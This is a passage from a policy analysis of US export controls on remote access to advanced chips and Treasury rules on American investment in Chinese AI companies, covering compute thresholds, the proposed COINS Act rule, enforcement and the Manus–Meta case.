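| Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data center outside the United States | Chips the supplier knows will go to a data center that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of computing power | November 19, 2026 |
| A data center that already gave Chinese companies that much | Continuing the service | February 17, 2027 |
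| Anyone supplying advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Any such chips, unless the buyer is American or has an American parent and the supplier files reports | November 19, 2026, with a month's grace for shipments already on their way |

"Chinese companies" here includes their foreign subsidiaries, and the rule treats companies from other countries under US arms embargoes the same way. A data center that misses the February deadline faces "future export restrictions", which presumably means trouble buying its next chips. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security promises to consider applications case by case, so the rule is not quite a ban.

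The threshold of 12 million units equals about 760 H100s or H200s, which count for about 15,800 units each. Renting that many for a year at $2 per chip-hour would cost a lab about $13 million. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours for the final training run of V3, the model it published in December 2024. The same run would take about five months on 760 H100s. A lab that stays under the threshold can still do real research, but it can't keep up with companies that train on tens of thousands of chips.

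A lab might try to rent 700 chips in each of ten places. The rule adds up the chips in "linked data centers", which the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites that share resources and balance work between them over a network. Ten unconnected sites may escape the rule. They would be fine for answering customers' questions, which need only a few chips each, but almost useless for training one large model.

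It is less clear whether the rule counts ten small Chinese customers in one building separately or together. The bureau's introduction refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and elsewhere for "companies". If the rule counts them together, a data center may have to turn away a small start-up because it already serves a large customer.

The rule also exempts recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. This could help ByteDance a lot, because TikTok depends on one. The same chips can often train a language model at night, and an inspector would have trouble telling from outside which task they were running.

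Another gap is that a Chinese company may legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad, as *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out. Congress could change that. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and that senators have proposed other bills to track chips and to make allies match American limits on chipmaking tools.

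### The first weeks

By early December the rule was barely two weeks old and the deadline for existing data centers was more than two months away, so the early evidence is mostly warnings and stalled loans.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models. Alibaba warned that the rule might affect some plans for data centers abroad, though the company was still assessing the consequences. Both on-the-record statements appear in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026), an Associated Press report. Executives may find it convenient to blame the rule for delayed models, but listed companies also have good reason not to alarm their shareholders.

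Citing unnamed sources, The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all overseas access to Nvidia chips. If each release takes a fixed amount of compute, Moonshot must have been getting about half of its compute from Nvidia chips overseas.

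The evidence about Zhipu, or Z.ai, is more limited. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) names it with DeepSeek and Moonshot among the labs whose progress could slow, but this forecast is much weaker evidence than a missed release date would be.

Lenders reacted faster than the labs. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, although none had been cancelled. Much of this also comes from bankers Bloomberg did not name. In a signed report, analysts at S&P Global Ratings say they think lenders would stay cautious even if Washington reversed the rule.

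SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Nanos and his colleagues work, counts a larger total of $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to a summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Delayed contracts may still go ahead once the data centers have licences, so the final loss could be much smaller.

The best guide to how much China as a whole could lose is an October estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that overseas data centers could supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. If China's compute doubles every year and it loses that entire third, it would need about seven months of growth to make up the loss. That is a serious delay, but Chinese labs could still compete, and companies that rent little compute abroad would barely be affected.

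### What a lab buys with its money

Zhipu and MiniMax had to publish their accounts before listing in Hong Kong, so there are good figures for how Chinese labs spend money. Zhipu's prospectus shows that it spent about 2.2 billion yuan on research and development in 2024, including about 1.55 billion, or 71 percent, on computing services. MiniMax's shows that it spent about $180 million on research and development in the first nine months of 2025, close to four-fifths of it on cloud computing for training. Neither share includes the compute that the companies use to serve customers.

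So these labs spent, on average, 70 to 80 cents of each dollar investors gave them for research on compute. This weakens the claim that money can't buy chips. But these averages are from before the new rule, and a lab may not be able to spend its next dollar the same way.

If a lab spent 70 percent of the $20 million investment from earlier sections on rented chips, that $14 million would pay for 800 H100s for a year at $2 an hour per chip. Before November, the lab could have rented them in Malaysia without US government permission. Now 800 chips in one data center would exceed the threshold, and the data center would need a licence.

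**Smuggled chips.** Nanos and his colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that is roughly 750,000 chips. Part of their evidence comes from public trade statistics. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so Taiwanese servers routed through other countries count as trade between the two only in China's figures. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. Legal shipments of ordinary servers explain some of this gap, but the servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is far too much for ordinary servers. Nanos and his colleagues estimate the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

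SemiAnalysis sells data on the chip industry, and outsiders can't check its private sources. But if the estimate is even roughly right, buyers in China have been spending very large sums on chips they were not supposed to have. Most of that money probably did not come from venture capital, since companies like Alibaba can pay from their profits. Alibaba's capital spending in a single quarter of 2026 was about as large as DeepSeek's entire first outside funding round.

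The new rule should make smuggling harder, because sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to the countries that smugglers have used most. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four of those countries. But the rule could also increase demand for smuggled chips, because some labs that could rent chips legally will lose that option and have more reason to break the law.

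Buying Chinese chips is legal, and the new rule gives labs more reason to do it, but there aren't enough chips. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, explains why in Differentiated Understanding's *Paul Triolo on Chinese labs makings chips, SMIC, Huawei*. Nearly all of China's advanced AI chips come from SMIC, which cannot buy the best machines for printing circuits and has to push older ones to their limits. A wafer of AI chips yields far fewer working chips than a wafer of phone chips. Huawei, at least five start-ups and the big cloud companies compete for SMIC's production, and DeepSeek and Zhipu now want to design chips too.

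Triolo heard in China that SMIC had promised wafers to a start-up, then cut its allocation when a big cloud company offered more money. If the story is true, a Chinese company can get more chips by paying more, but those chips would otherwise have gone to another Chinese company. An investor who backs the winning bidder would speed up that lab and slow down a rival, without changing China's total chip supply in the short run.

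Go back to the $14 million. If equivalent Chinese computing costs twice as much, the lab gets the equivalent of 400 H100s for a year instead of 800. If half of those would otherwise have gone to other Chinese AI companies, the gain to Chinese AI as a whole is only 200. The chip controls have then done three-quarters of the work of an investment ban, with respect to this part of the money. (The price and the fraction are invented, but the calculation shows which numbers matter.)

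Higher prices also encourage more production. Triolo expected SMIC to perhaps double its capacity for advanced chips within about six months. When labs raise money to buy chips, some of it eventually pays for new production lines, which help every Chinese lab. DeepSeek would presumably also spend part of its funding on a chip design team, so investing in DeepSeek now also means investing a little in China's chip industry. The November rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to have their chips made abroad, because it gives factories outside China fewer ways to show that they may accept such orders.

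Money for salaries is harder to block, and a shortage of chips may make it more valuable. Suppose a lab with 10,000 chips spends $10 million a year on 20 engineers, who find ways to train models with a tenth less computing power. The improvement is worth about 1,000 extra chips, which would cost $17.5 million a year to rent. If the lab can't rent them at any price, hiring the engineers may be the only way to do more research. The bottleneck argument is weakest here because it assumes a lab needs chips and people in fixed proportions.

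Labs also pay experts to write and grade training examples, and they can pay for answers from American models to use in distillation. The chip rule doesn't directly affect either purchase. A lab with too few chips to generate its own training data might spend more on both.

### What the controls have achieved since 2022

Supporters of the controls can point to a large gap in computing power. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, estimated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) that Huawei would produce about 5 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and about 2 percent as much in 2027. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked and China had 15 percent. That study covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, and Chinese companies have reasons not to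 disclose their machines.

The controls caused only part of the gap. American companies also spend far more on AI than Chinese ones, so they would have more chips even in a free market. But Tencent's complaint suggests that American chips matter. Tencent has plenty of money and its own chip designers, and its president still said that everyone in China would have less advanced compute to work with.

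The opposing case starts with efficiency. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3 cost about $5.6 million, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour. The figure leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and failed runs, so developing the model cost more, but the run was still very cheap. DeepSeek's engineers had written special software to make up for the slow connections between H800 chips, so in this case an American restriction did shape Chinese research.

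The restriction did not necessarily help China overall. DeepSeek published its methods, and American labs could use them on many more chips. An efficiency trick closes the gap only if the leader can't copy it or already knows it. DeepSeek's engineers might also have done something more useful with the time they spent working around the H800.

The argument about chipmaking is stronger. Triolo thinks the controls pushed China to improve everything at once, including chip designs, memory, packaging and software, and that asking whether China can match Nvidia's best chip misses this. Lau, Tencent's president, also expects all Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips in the long run. Triolo advises companies that do business in China, and Lau would like the controls to end, but both their claims are plausible.

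Some of the effort came before the controls, though. In July 2022, three months before the first broad restrictions, analysts at TechInsights found that SMIC was already making chips at 7 nanometers, the generation it still depends on. Washington had blacklisted Huawei in 2019, and the Dutch government had refused SMIC the most advanced printing machine at about the same time. Earlier American pressure may therefore be partly responsible for the effort, but the October 2022 controls can't have started it.

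Both readings could be right, because the controls could slow Chinese labs in 2027 and still give China a better chip industry in 2035. In that case, someone who expects an intelligence explosion before 2030 would think the controls were a good idea, but someone who expects AI to spread slowly through the economy over decades might think they were a mistake.

If Moonshot was renting much of its compute abroad, Kimi K3 is weak evidence of what a lab can do without American chips, and people are wrong to cite its success as proof that the controls failed. The next year should provide a better test. If Chinese labs release major models as often as before, despite losing most of their overseas compute, chips were less of a bottleneck than either side thought.

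### When investment limits add something

The most useful number would be the price of computing in China relative to elsewhere. If an hour on an H100 costs $2 in Texas and the equivalent costs $3 in Shanghai, a dollar buys two-thirds as much compute there, and an American investment still helps a Chinese lab a lot. If the equivalent costs $20 in Shanghai, a dollar buys a tenth as much, as the earlier calculation about an intelligence explosion assumed.

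When the chip controls make chips very expensive, limits on American investment in a famous lab's late funding round mostly duplicate the controls. Other investors would replace nearly all of the American money, and the rest would not have bought many chips. When chips are available at a modest premium, the two policies reinforce each other, because the controls raise the price of chips and an investment limit leaves the lab with less money to buy them. Even then, the limit achieves little if Tencent replaces the American money.

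Investment limits support the chip controls most when they block money for companies that make chips, memory or chipmaking tools. An AI developer such as Moonshot would use the money to buy chips from a scarce supply, while a toolmaker could help increase that supply for everyone. Walden invested early in the chipmaker SMIC, and a chip control twenty years later could not undo that investment.

Another reason to have investment limits as well as chip controls is that the bureau can loosen a chip control in a day, as it did for the H200 in January 2026, and tighten one just as fast. A lab that raises money when it can't buy chips can keep the money and buy them when the policy changes. Investment limits therefore matter more if the controls are likely to keep changing than if they are likely to last.

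American money also funds data centres that serve Chinese companies, which gets little attention in either debate. The American private equity firm Bain Capital backs Bridge Data Centres, whose Malaysian buildings serve ByteDance among others. When the rule came out, Bridge was seeking a $6.6 billion loan, with Citigroup and JPMorgan involved. That is 330 times the $20 million venture investment. A ban on buying shares in Chinese AI companies would probably not cover the loan, because the borrower isn't Chinese, so here the chip rule does something that an investment rule can't.

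Chip controls do little to restrict companies that need few chips. The factory-software company in Suzhou could probably run its repair tool on a few dozen chips, and stay far below the threshold by using some Chinese ones and renting the rest abroad. American money is as useful to that company as it was before November.

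## Can a rule separate applications from frontier models?

Chip controls hardly affect companies that need few chips, so whether Americans can fund Chinese application companies depends mostly on the investment rules. In the current rule, the Treasury distinguished AI it considered dangerous from other AI. In October 2026 it proposed to drop the distinction and ban investment in both.

### Who has to obey

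The current rule, the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024), applies to American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organized under American law, and anyone in the United States. An American company must also report its foreign subsidiaries' deals and take reasonable steps to prevent any that the rule bans. An American executive at a foreign fund may not direct a banned deal but can step aside and let colleagues decide.

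The rule applies only if the company receiving the money is Chinese, which includes Hong Kong and Macau. A company counts if it is incorporated in China or has its headquarters or top management there, so a Cayman holding company run from Beijing counts. A company anywhere also counts if Chinese citizens or companies own at least half of it. Chinese citizens with American green cards don't count towards the half, but those on work visas do. As written, the rule can therefore apply to a start-up in San Francisco whose founders are still waiting for green cards. The investor Bohan Lou noticed that some American firms avoid companies owned mostly by Chinese citizens, and this may be one reason why.

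The company must also do certain kinds of work in AI, chips or quantum technology. A parent company that does none of this work still counts if companies that do account for more than half of its revenue, profit or spending. So an investor can't get around the rule by buying into a lab's holding company, but the rule doesn't cover a supermarket chain with a small AI subsidiary.

### Which deals count

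The rule covers buying shares, making a loan that converts into shares, entering a joint venture, or setting up a new Chinese business to do the restricted work. It doesn't cover an ordinary bank loan unless the loan gives the lender a share of the profits, board seats or similar rights.

According to the Congressional Research Service, no official reviews these deals case by case, as a US government committee does for foreign investments in America. Investors decide for themselves whether a deal is banned, requires notice or is unrestricted. If it requires notice, they must file no later than 30 days after the deal closes. They must make a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" first, so an investor who avoids asking awkward questions can still be liable.

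An endowment that invests in an American venture fund has no duties under the rule, because the rule already applies to the fund. If the endowment invests in a Chinese fund instead, the rule can cover its stake when it knows the fund will probably invest in Chinese AI, chips or quantum technology. The endowment can avoid this by committing no more than $2 million, or by getting a binding promise that the fund won't use the endowment's money for restricted deals.

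That promise may achieve very little. Suppose an American endowment supplies $50 million of a $500 million Chinese fund on this condition, and the fund wants to invest $20 million in Moonshot. The fund can take the $20 million from its other limited partners and put more of the endowment's money into a noodle chain. Moonshot gets the same amount either way. The promise helps an endowment that is worried about complicity, but not one that wants to slow Moonshot down.

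The rule also exempts money that investors had committed under binding agreements before January 2, 2025. In September 2025 HongShan still had nearly $7 billion left from its 2022 fundraising, much of it American. If those commitments were binding, HongShan can keep investing American money in Chinese AI for years without its limited partners breaking the rule.

The largest exemption is for shares listed on any exchange in any country, as long as the buyer gets only the usual rights of a small shareholder. In the official notice of the rule, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), the U.S. Treasury said it wanted to restrict investments likely to bring a company "intangible benefits", such as prestige and help with management, as well as capital. A pension fund that buys shares on an exchange brings no such help, although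 it supplies capital if the company is issuing new shares.

The exemption for publicly traded securities can produce odd results. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List blacklist, which barred Americans from investing in the company privately. A year later Zhipu listed in Hong Kong, and Americans could buy its shares. A few weeks before the listing, the Treasury had issued seven more FAQs about the rule, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *New guidance on OISP’s publicly traded securities exception and the COINS Act* (2026).

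### The tests for AI

A Chinese AI developer falls under the current rule if it meets any one of these tests:

| Test | Investor must notify the Treasury | Investment is illegal |
|---|---|---|
| Military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use | The system's design allows for such a use | The system is only for such a use, or the company intends one |
| Cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or control of robots | The company intends one of these uses | No separate ban |
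| Computing operations used in training | More than 10^23 | More than 10^25 |
| The same, for a system trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 | More than 10^24 |
| Company on certain US blacklists | | The company does anything else in this table |

Penetration testing means attacking a computer network, usually with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. Maintaining combat systems counts as a military use, so software for repairing pumps meets that test if the company also intends it for tanks. A small model that recommends shirts to online shoppers meets none of these tests.

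### How much training is 10^25 operations?

A standard estimate of the compute that goes into training a language model is:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The model uses about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to process each token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 says that the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and that DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore:

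6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

This is 33 times the threshold for notice but only a third of the threshold for a ban. Going by training compute alone, an American could have invested in DeepSeek and filed a form afterwards. (Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give about 6 × 10^25 and put V3 well over the line.)

The developers of other well-known open-weight models have published enough to make the same estimate:

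| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Notice |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B (April 2025) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | Notice |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | Notice |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Ban, if Meta were Chinese |

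So the ban threshold missed some of the strongest Chinese models of the rule's first year. A limit of 10^24 would have caught all three.

At the efficiency of V3's $5.6 million training run, reaching the notice threshold of 10^23 operations would cost about $170,000, and reaching the ban threshold of 10^25 would cost about $17 million. A start-up could therefore pass the notice threshold with its first serious funding, and a single $20 million investment would pay for a run that crosses the ban threshold.

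Both thresholds also become less meaningful as training methods improve. If efficiency doubles every six months, as Forethought estimates, a model that took 10^25 operations to train at the start of 2025 would take about 6 × 10^23 two years later. Distillation weakens the thresholds further, because it can give a small model some of a large one's ability with much less training.

The Treasury foresaw some of this. The rule requires it to review the thresholds periodically and allows it to change them by public notice.

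### Building on another company's model

The rule counts any software that runs partly on an AI model as an AI system, which takes in a large share of new software. But it covers only companies that "develop" such a system, and the Treasury defined that word to include design and "substantive modification". Under a note in the rule, a company whose product runs on somebody else's model develops an AI system only if it does this kind of work on the model itself.

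The Suzhou company in the earlier example uses an American model without changing it, so it isn't an AI developer under the current rule. An American fund can invest in it without telling anyone. The same is true if the company buys access to an unmodified Chinese model.

Many companies go further and fine-tune a model, which means training it a little more on their own examples. Fine-tuning for internal, non-commercial use generally doesn't count as development, so a bank can fine-tune a model to answer its employees' questions without becoming an AI developer. But the exception doesn't cover several uses, including controlling robots. If a Chinese carmaker fine-tunes a model to run the robots in its own plant, an American who invests in it privately has to notify the Treasury.

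The rule is less clear about fine-tuning a model for a product the company sells. Whether this counts depends on whether the change to the model is "substantive", which the rule doesn't define. The exception for internal use would be pointless if commercial fine-tuning never counted, so an investor should assume it sometimes does.

Read literally, the thresholds count all the compute that went into a system, including the original developer's training. If the Suzhou company fine-tunes an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^25 operations to train, an investment in the company could be illegal, even if the fine-tuning cost a few thousand dollars. If it fine-tunes DeepSeek-V3 instead, the investor only has to file a notice.

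Under these definitions, companies that buy from American labs often get more lenient treatment than those that adapt Chinese open-weight models. That suits people who want to fund Chinese applications because those applications bring business to American labs, although the Treasury probably didn't intend it. But a company that only buys answers from DeepSeek gets the same treatment as one that buys them from OpenAI.

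### The COINS Act

The current rule is based on a national emergency that President Biden declared in 2023, and a later president could have ended the rule by ending the emergency. Congress gave the program its own law, the COINS Act, in December 2025. According to White & Case's *NDAA for FY 2026 and the impending changes*, the Treasury has 450 days to issue regulations under the act, so the deadline is March 13, 2027.

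Congress extended the program beyond China to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and added supercomputing and hypersonic weapons to the restricted technologies. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the act also covers companies under the "direction or control" of a Chinese entity, which is broader than a test based on owning half the shares.

But Congress did not tell the Treasury to ban all investment in AI. The COINS Act lets the Treasury secretary set the technical limits that determine which investments are illegal and which only require notice, according to a Treasury announcement, *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026). The Treasury could have lowered its thresholds and kept both categories.

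### The proposed rule

Treasury's proposal of October 22, 2026 has no training thresholds. It would ban investment in Chinese companies that develop any "super intelligence system", according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI of any capability, so the term would include a camera that uses AI to spot faulty bottle caps.

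Rhodium Group says the Treasury dropped thresholds because AI is advancing too fast for any single number to identify advanced models. Rhodium reads the new definition as covering anything that runs on a model, including software agents, industrial robots, driverless vehicles and drones.

The effect on application companies depends heavily on how the final rule defines "develop". The US Department of the Treasury says the proposal keeps some of the current definitions where they are consistent with the new law. If a company still counts as developing an AI system only when it modifies a model, Americans could keep investing in companies that use American models without modifying them. Rhodium's inclusion of agent software suggests investors shouldn't count on this. Application investors who comment on the proposal should, above all, ask the Treasury to clarify this point.

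The proposal would also make it harder for a company to stop counting as Chinese. Under the current rule, a start-up that moves its headquarters to Singapore while its Chinese founders keep 45 percent of the shares may no longer count as Chinese. Under the proposal, it would still count if the founders could direct its management by contract or if its main business activities were still in Wuhan. Rhodium thinks the Treasury wrote this with Manus in mind, after having trouble justifying its inquiry into Benchmark's investment.

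Reports differ on how the proposal treats small investments. The Associated Press said the rule would apply only to investments of more than $50,000. Radar Digital's *US broadens proposal for a veto on AI investments in China* (2026), which is more detailed and probably right, says the $50,000 limit covers an investor's total over 12 months and removes only the duty to notify, so a ban would apply at any amount. The limit would be of little use to AI investors, because the proposal moves AI developers from the notice category to the banned one. Someone who put $25,000 into a friend's AI start-up in Shenzhen, for example, would be breaking the law.

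The public can comment on the proposed rule until December 7, 2026. Wiley explains in *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rules Add Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026) that the new rule would not be retroactive and that the current one stays in force until the Treasury finalizes its replacement. An American fund could still buy into a robot maker in January 2027 and only have to file a notice. But buying more shares later would be a new transaction, and the new rule would probably ban it. If the company then issued a quarter more shares to other investors, the fund's 10 percent stake would shrink to 8 percent.

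### Four deals under both rules

Suppose an American fund wants to make each of these investments:

| Investment | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Private round at a frontier lab in Beijing | Illegal if the lab has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations, is on a blacklist or intends military use; otherwise notice | Illegal |
| Chinese company whose agent runs on an unmodified American model | Usually no restriction | Illegal on Rhodium's reading; possibly no restriction if "develop" keeps its current meaning |
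| Factory-robot maker that trains its own control software | Notice; illegal if the company is on a blacklist or intends military use | Illegal |
| Hong Kong-listed shares in an AI company, with no special rights | No restriction | No restriction |

The current rule treats a robot maker the same as a frontier lab that keeps its training runs below 10^25 operations, which is hard to defend if frontier labs are the greater danger. The proposal addresses this by banning investment in both. It also bans investment in some companies that seem less dangerous than either, while anyone can still buy shares in Zhipu and MiniMax.

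If the Treasury is right that an investor's help matters more than its money, this inconsistency is less serious than it looks. But American help is worth almost nothing to a famous lab and perhaps a few million dollars to a young start-up. On the Treasury's theory, then, the ban would most affect small companies, many of which do nothing dangerous.

Neither rule covers a robot arm that repeats a fixed program, because the arm doesn't use AI. A maker of ordinary welding arms could take American money today without anyone filing a notice, then lose access to it later by adding a camera and a model that adjusts the weld.

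### Enforcement so far

The Treasury received about 100 notices in the rule's first 21 months, from venture firms, asset managers, banks and individual investors. This count doesn't measure how many illegal deals investors abandoned, because they don't have to report deals they abandon. The Treasury says it also monitors deals that investors may have wrongly failed to report.

The Treasury has fined at least one company. AiSeek's *U.S. Treasury proposes expanding high-tech investment restrictions on China* (2026) reports a $200,000 penalty in July 2026 against an American company whose subsidiary had put $92,500 into a Chinese AI and robotics company without reporting it. The fine was more than twice the investment, which is a strong warning for such a small deal. The maximum civil penalty is about $250,000 or twice the transaction, whichever is greater, so the limit for a $20 million deal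 would have been $40 million. A person who deliberately breaks the rule can go to prison for up to 20 years, and the Treasury can force an investor to sell an illegal stake.

Small cases like this one don't show that the Treasury could police a complicated rule. According to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026), Congress authorized up to $150 million to run the program, but the Treasury requested less than $10 million and seven new employees. Ryan Majerus, a former US trade official, told the Associated Press that he expects the final changes to be "more enforcement-minded". Stricter enforcement will be difficult with so few people.

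### Arguments for a flat ban

A flat ban is easier to enforce. Officials only have to find out whether a company develops AI, which it probably advertises, and not how many operations it used to train its largest model or what its managers intend. A start-up that wants American money has a reason to describe a military product as a civilian one, or to report a training run just below the limit.

This argument is stronger for intentions than for compute. At the efficiency of DeepSeek-V3, a training run of 10^25 operations would take about 8.5 million chip-hours and cost about $17 million. A start-up would have trouble hiding that expense from an investor who sees its accounts. Under the current rule, investors are already expected to ask for this kind of information.

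Supporters of a flat ban can also argue that thresholds have already failed once. DeepSeek and Moonshot got close to the frontier with models well below the limit. The Treasury could have lowered the limit, but it would have had to keep lowering it, each time in response to a model that already existed.

Training compute was never a good measure of how dangerous a robot is. A model that steers a drone towards a target may need far less compute to train than a chatbot. Anyone who worries mainly about China's military-industrial capacity has good reason to reject a rule based on compute, because it would allow investment in many of the companies they are worried about.

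### Arguments for a narrow line

The main objection to a flat ban is that AI is becoming a normal part of software. If the ban keeps the current definition, an AI system is roughly anything that learns from data and makes a prediction, recommendation or decision. An online clothing shop that builds its own recommendation system could count as an AI developer. Within a few years, a ban on funding Chinese companies that develop AI could cover almost any Chinese technology company. Some people want a ban that broad, but they should argue for it openly and explain why companies like the clothing shop are a threat.

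A narrow rule also gives companies a reason to behave well. Under the current rule, a Chinese founder who wants American money can turn down police contracts and use an American lab's model without modifying it. Under a flat ban, neither choice would help the founder get that money, so the founder would lose this reason to refuse police contracts. There is little evidence that American investors improve the behavior of Chinese companies, but a clear legal condition might work better than an investor's advice, since the company would know what it would lose by breaking it.

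A flat ban would also end the notices the Treasury now receives about AI deals, so officials would find it harder to learn which applications are dangerous.

Jason Chipman of WilmerHale told the Associated Press that the new rule would require "more substantial compliance programs". His firm advises companies on such programs, but he is probably right, and some of the cost will fall on investors who don't intend to fund AI. For example, a fund that wants to buy a Chinese packaging company will have to find out whether any of the company's engineers have trained a model.

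### When an application company starts training models

The best argument for a flat ban is that companies change, as ByteDance did when it went from making apps to training frontier models. The current rule doesn't deal with this, because it depends on what the company is doing when the investor buys the shares. If the company starts training frontier models two years later, the investor can keep the stake.

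How much this matters depends on how many application companies go on to become labs. Suppose, for illustration, that three out of every 100 do, and that each of the other 97 deals is worth $5 million to Americans in profits and cheaper goods. A flat ban would give up $485 million to prevent three bad investments, so it would be worthwhile only if each of those three would do more than about $162 million of harm.

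In the earlier calculation about an intelligence explosion, the expected cost of investing $20 million in a Chinese lab ranged from $10 million to $2 billion, depending on other investors and the supply of chips. The flat ban is a very good idea if the cost is near the top of that range, but a bad one if it is near the bottom. A young application company is somewhere in between, because it can't replace American money as easily as a famous lab can, but it is also far from being dangerous.

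A narrower rule could prevent some of this harm. The current rule already treats each new purchase of shares as a separate transaction, so an investor can't put more money into a company that has since crossed the ban threshold. The Treasury could also require the first investment contract to include a promise by the company not to train large models, and a right for the investor to make the company buy back the shares if it does. The early money would still have helped the company, and a Chinese court might not enforce the contract. But the investor would no longer profit from a company's move into training large models, so would have a reason to choose companies that were unlikely to do it.

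The Treasury could also measure spending instead of operations. A ban on investing in companies that spend more than, say, $10 million a year on training and research compute would easily have covered Zhipu, which spent more than $200 million in 2024, and MiniMax, but not the company in Suzhou. Auditors can check spending more easily than operations. The threshold would also need updating less often, because frontier labs have responded to better efficiency by spending more. The rule would have to count computing that a shareholder provides free or at a discount, since Alibaba reportedly paid for part of its Moonshot stake in cloud credits.

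A spending test does nothing about a cheap model that controls a dangerous robot. The Treasury would still need a test based on use for robots, and the current one is too vague. It doesn't define "control of robotic systems", so it doesn't distinguish a machine that stacks boxes from one that could carry a rifle. The Treasury could require notice of investments in companies that make fixed factory machines, and ban investment in companies that make armed or all-terrain robots or sell to arms plants. Officials would get some of these cases wrong, but they already make similar judgments about chips and machine tools.

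The Treasury could keep the flat ban and still allow harmless deals one at a time. The current rule lets it exempt a transaction in the national interest, considering factors such as American supply chains, and attach binding conditions. The COINS Act keeps a similar power for the president. An American robot company that needs Chinese motors might get an exemption to invest in its supplier. But a start-up that is closing a round in three weeks can't wait for an official to review an exemption request, and its founders will probably take the money from an investor who doesn't need permission.

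## What the Manus case shows about keeping an investment

US rules determine whether an American can invest in a Chinese AI company, but getting the money out can also depend on Beijing. In spring 2025 the Californian firm Benchmark invested in Manus, which makes AI agents. Benchmark sold its stake to Meta that December, and four months later the Chinese government ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

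### From Beijing to Singapore

Butterfly Effect started in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. Its agent, Manus, browses the internet and writes reports for users. Manus became famous around the world soon after its launch in March 2025, and Benchmark then led a $75 million round in the company at a valuation of roughly $500 million. The earlier investors were Tencent, HongShan and ZhenFund, a Chinese seed fund.

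Semafor reported that Benchmark's lawyers had cleared the deal because Manus built its product on other companies' models instead of training its own, and because its parent was a Cayman company. Both arguments had weaknesses. Manus's chief scientist, Ji Yichao, had said publicly that the agent used fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen models as well as Anthropic's Claude. Under the US outbound investment rule, fine-tuning for a commercial product may count as AI development, and a Cayman company counts as Chinese if its managers run it from China.

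But if the lawyers were wrong, Benchmark had probably failed to file a required notice rather than made a banned investment. The largest open model in Alibaba's then-current Qwen2.5 series had 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, which implies about 8 × 10^24 operations. That is above the rule's threshold for notice but below its threshold for a ban.

By May 2025 the Treasury was asking Benchmark about the deal. It has announced no finding or penalty, and the public doesn't know whether the inquiry is closed.

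Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer and laid off employees in China. Its founders also turned down money from Chinese local governments, according to The Decoder's *Meta pays $3 billion for Manus AI* (2025). eWeek's *Manus Separates From Meta as $2 Billion AI Deal Falls Apart* says the move gave Manus access to American models and advanced chips. Manus was already using Claude, so the move probably made its access to American models more secure but didn't create it.

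Manus announced on December 29, 2025 that it was joining Meta. Most reports put the price at a little over $2 billion, though The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal figure of $2.5 billion, plus $500 million to retain employees. Fortune's *Meta claims 'no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI'* (2025) reports that Meta promised to remove the remaining Chinese shareholders. Manus was also to close its remaining operations in China. These promises answered American objections to the deal, but they also made clear to Beijing that it was about to lose the company completely.

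### Beijing undoes the sale

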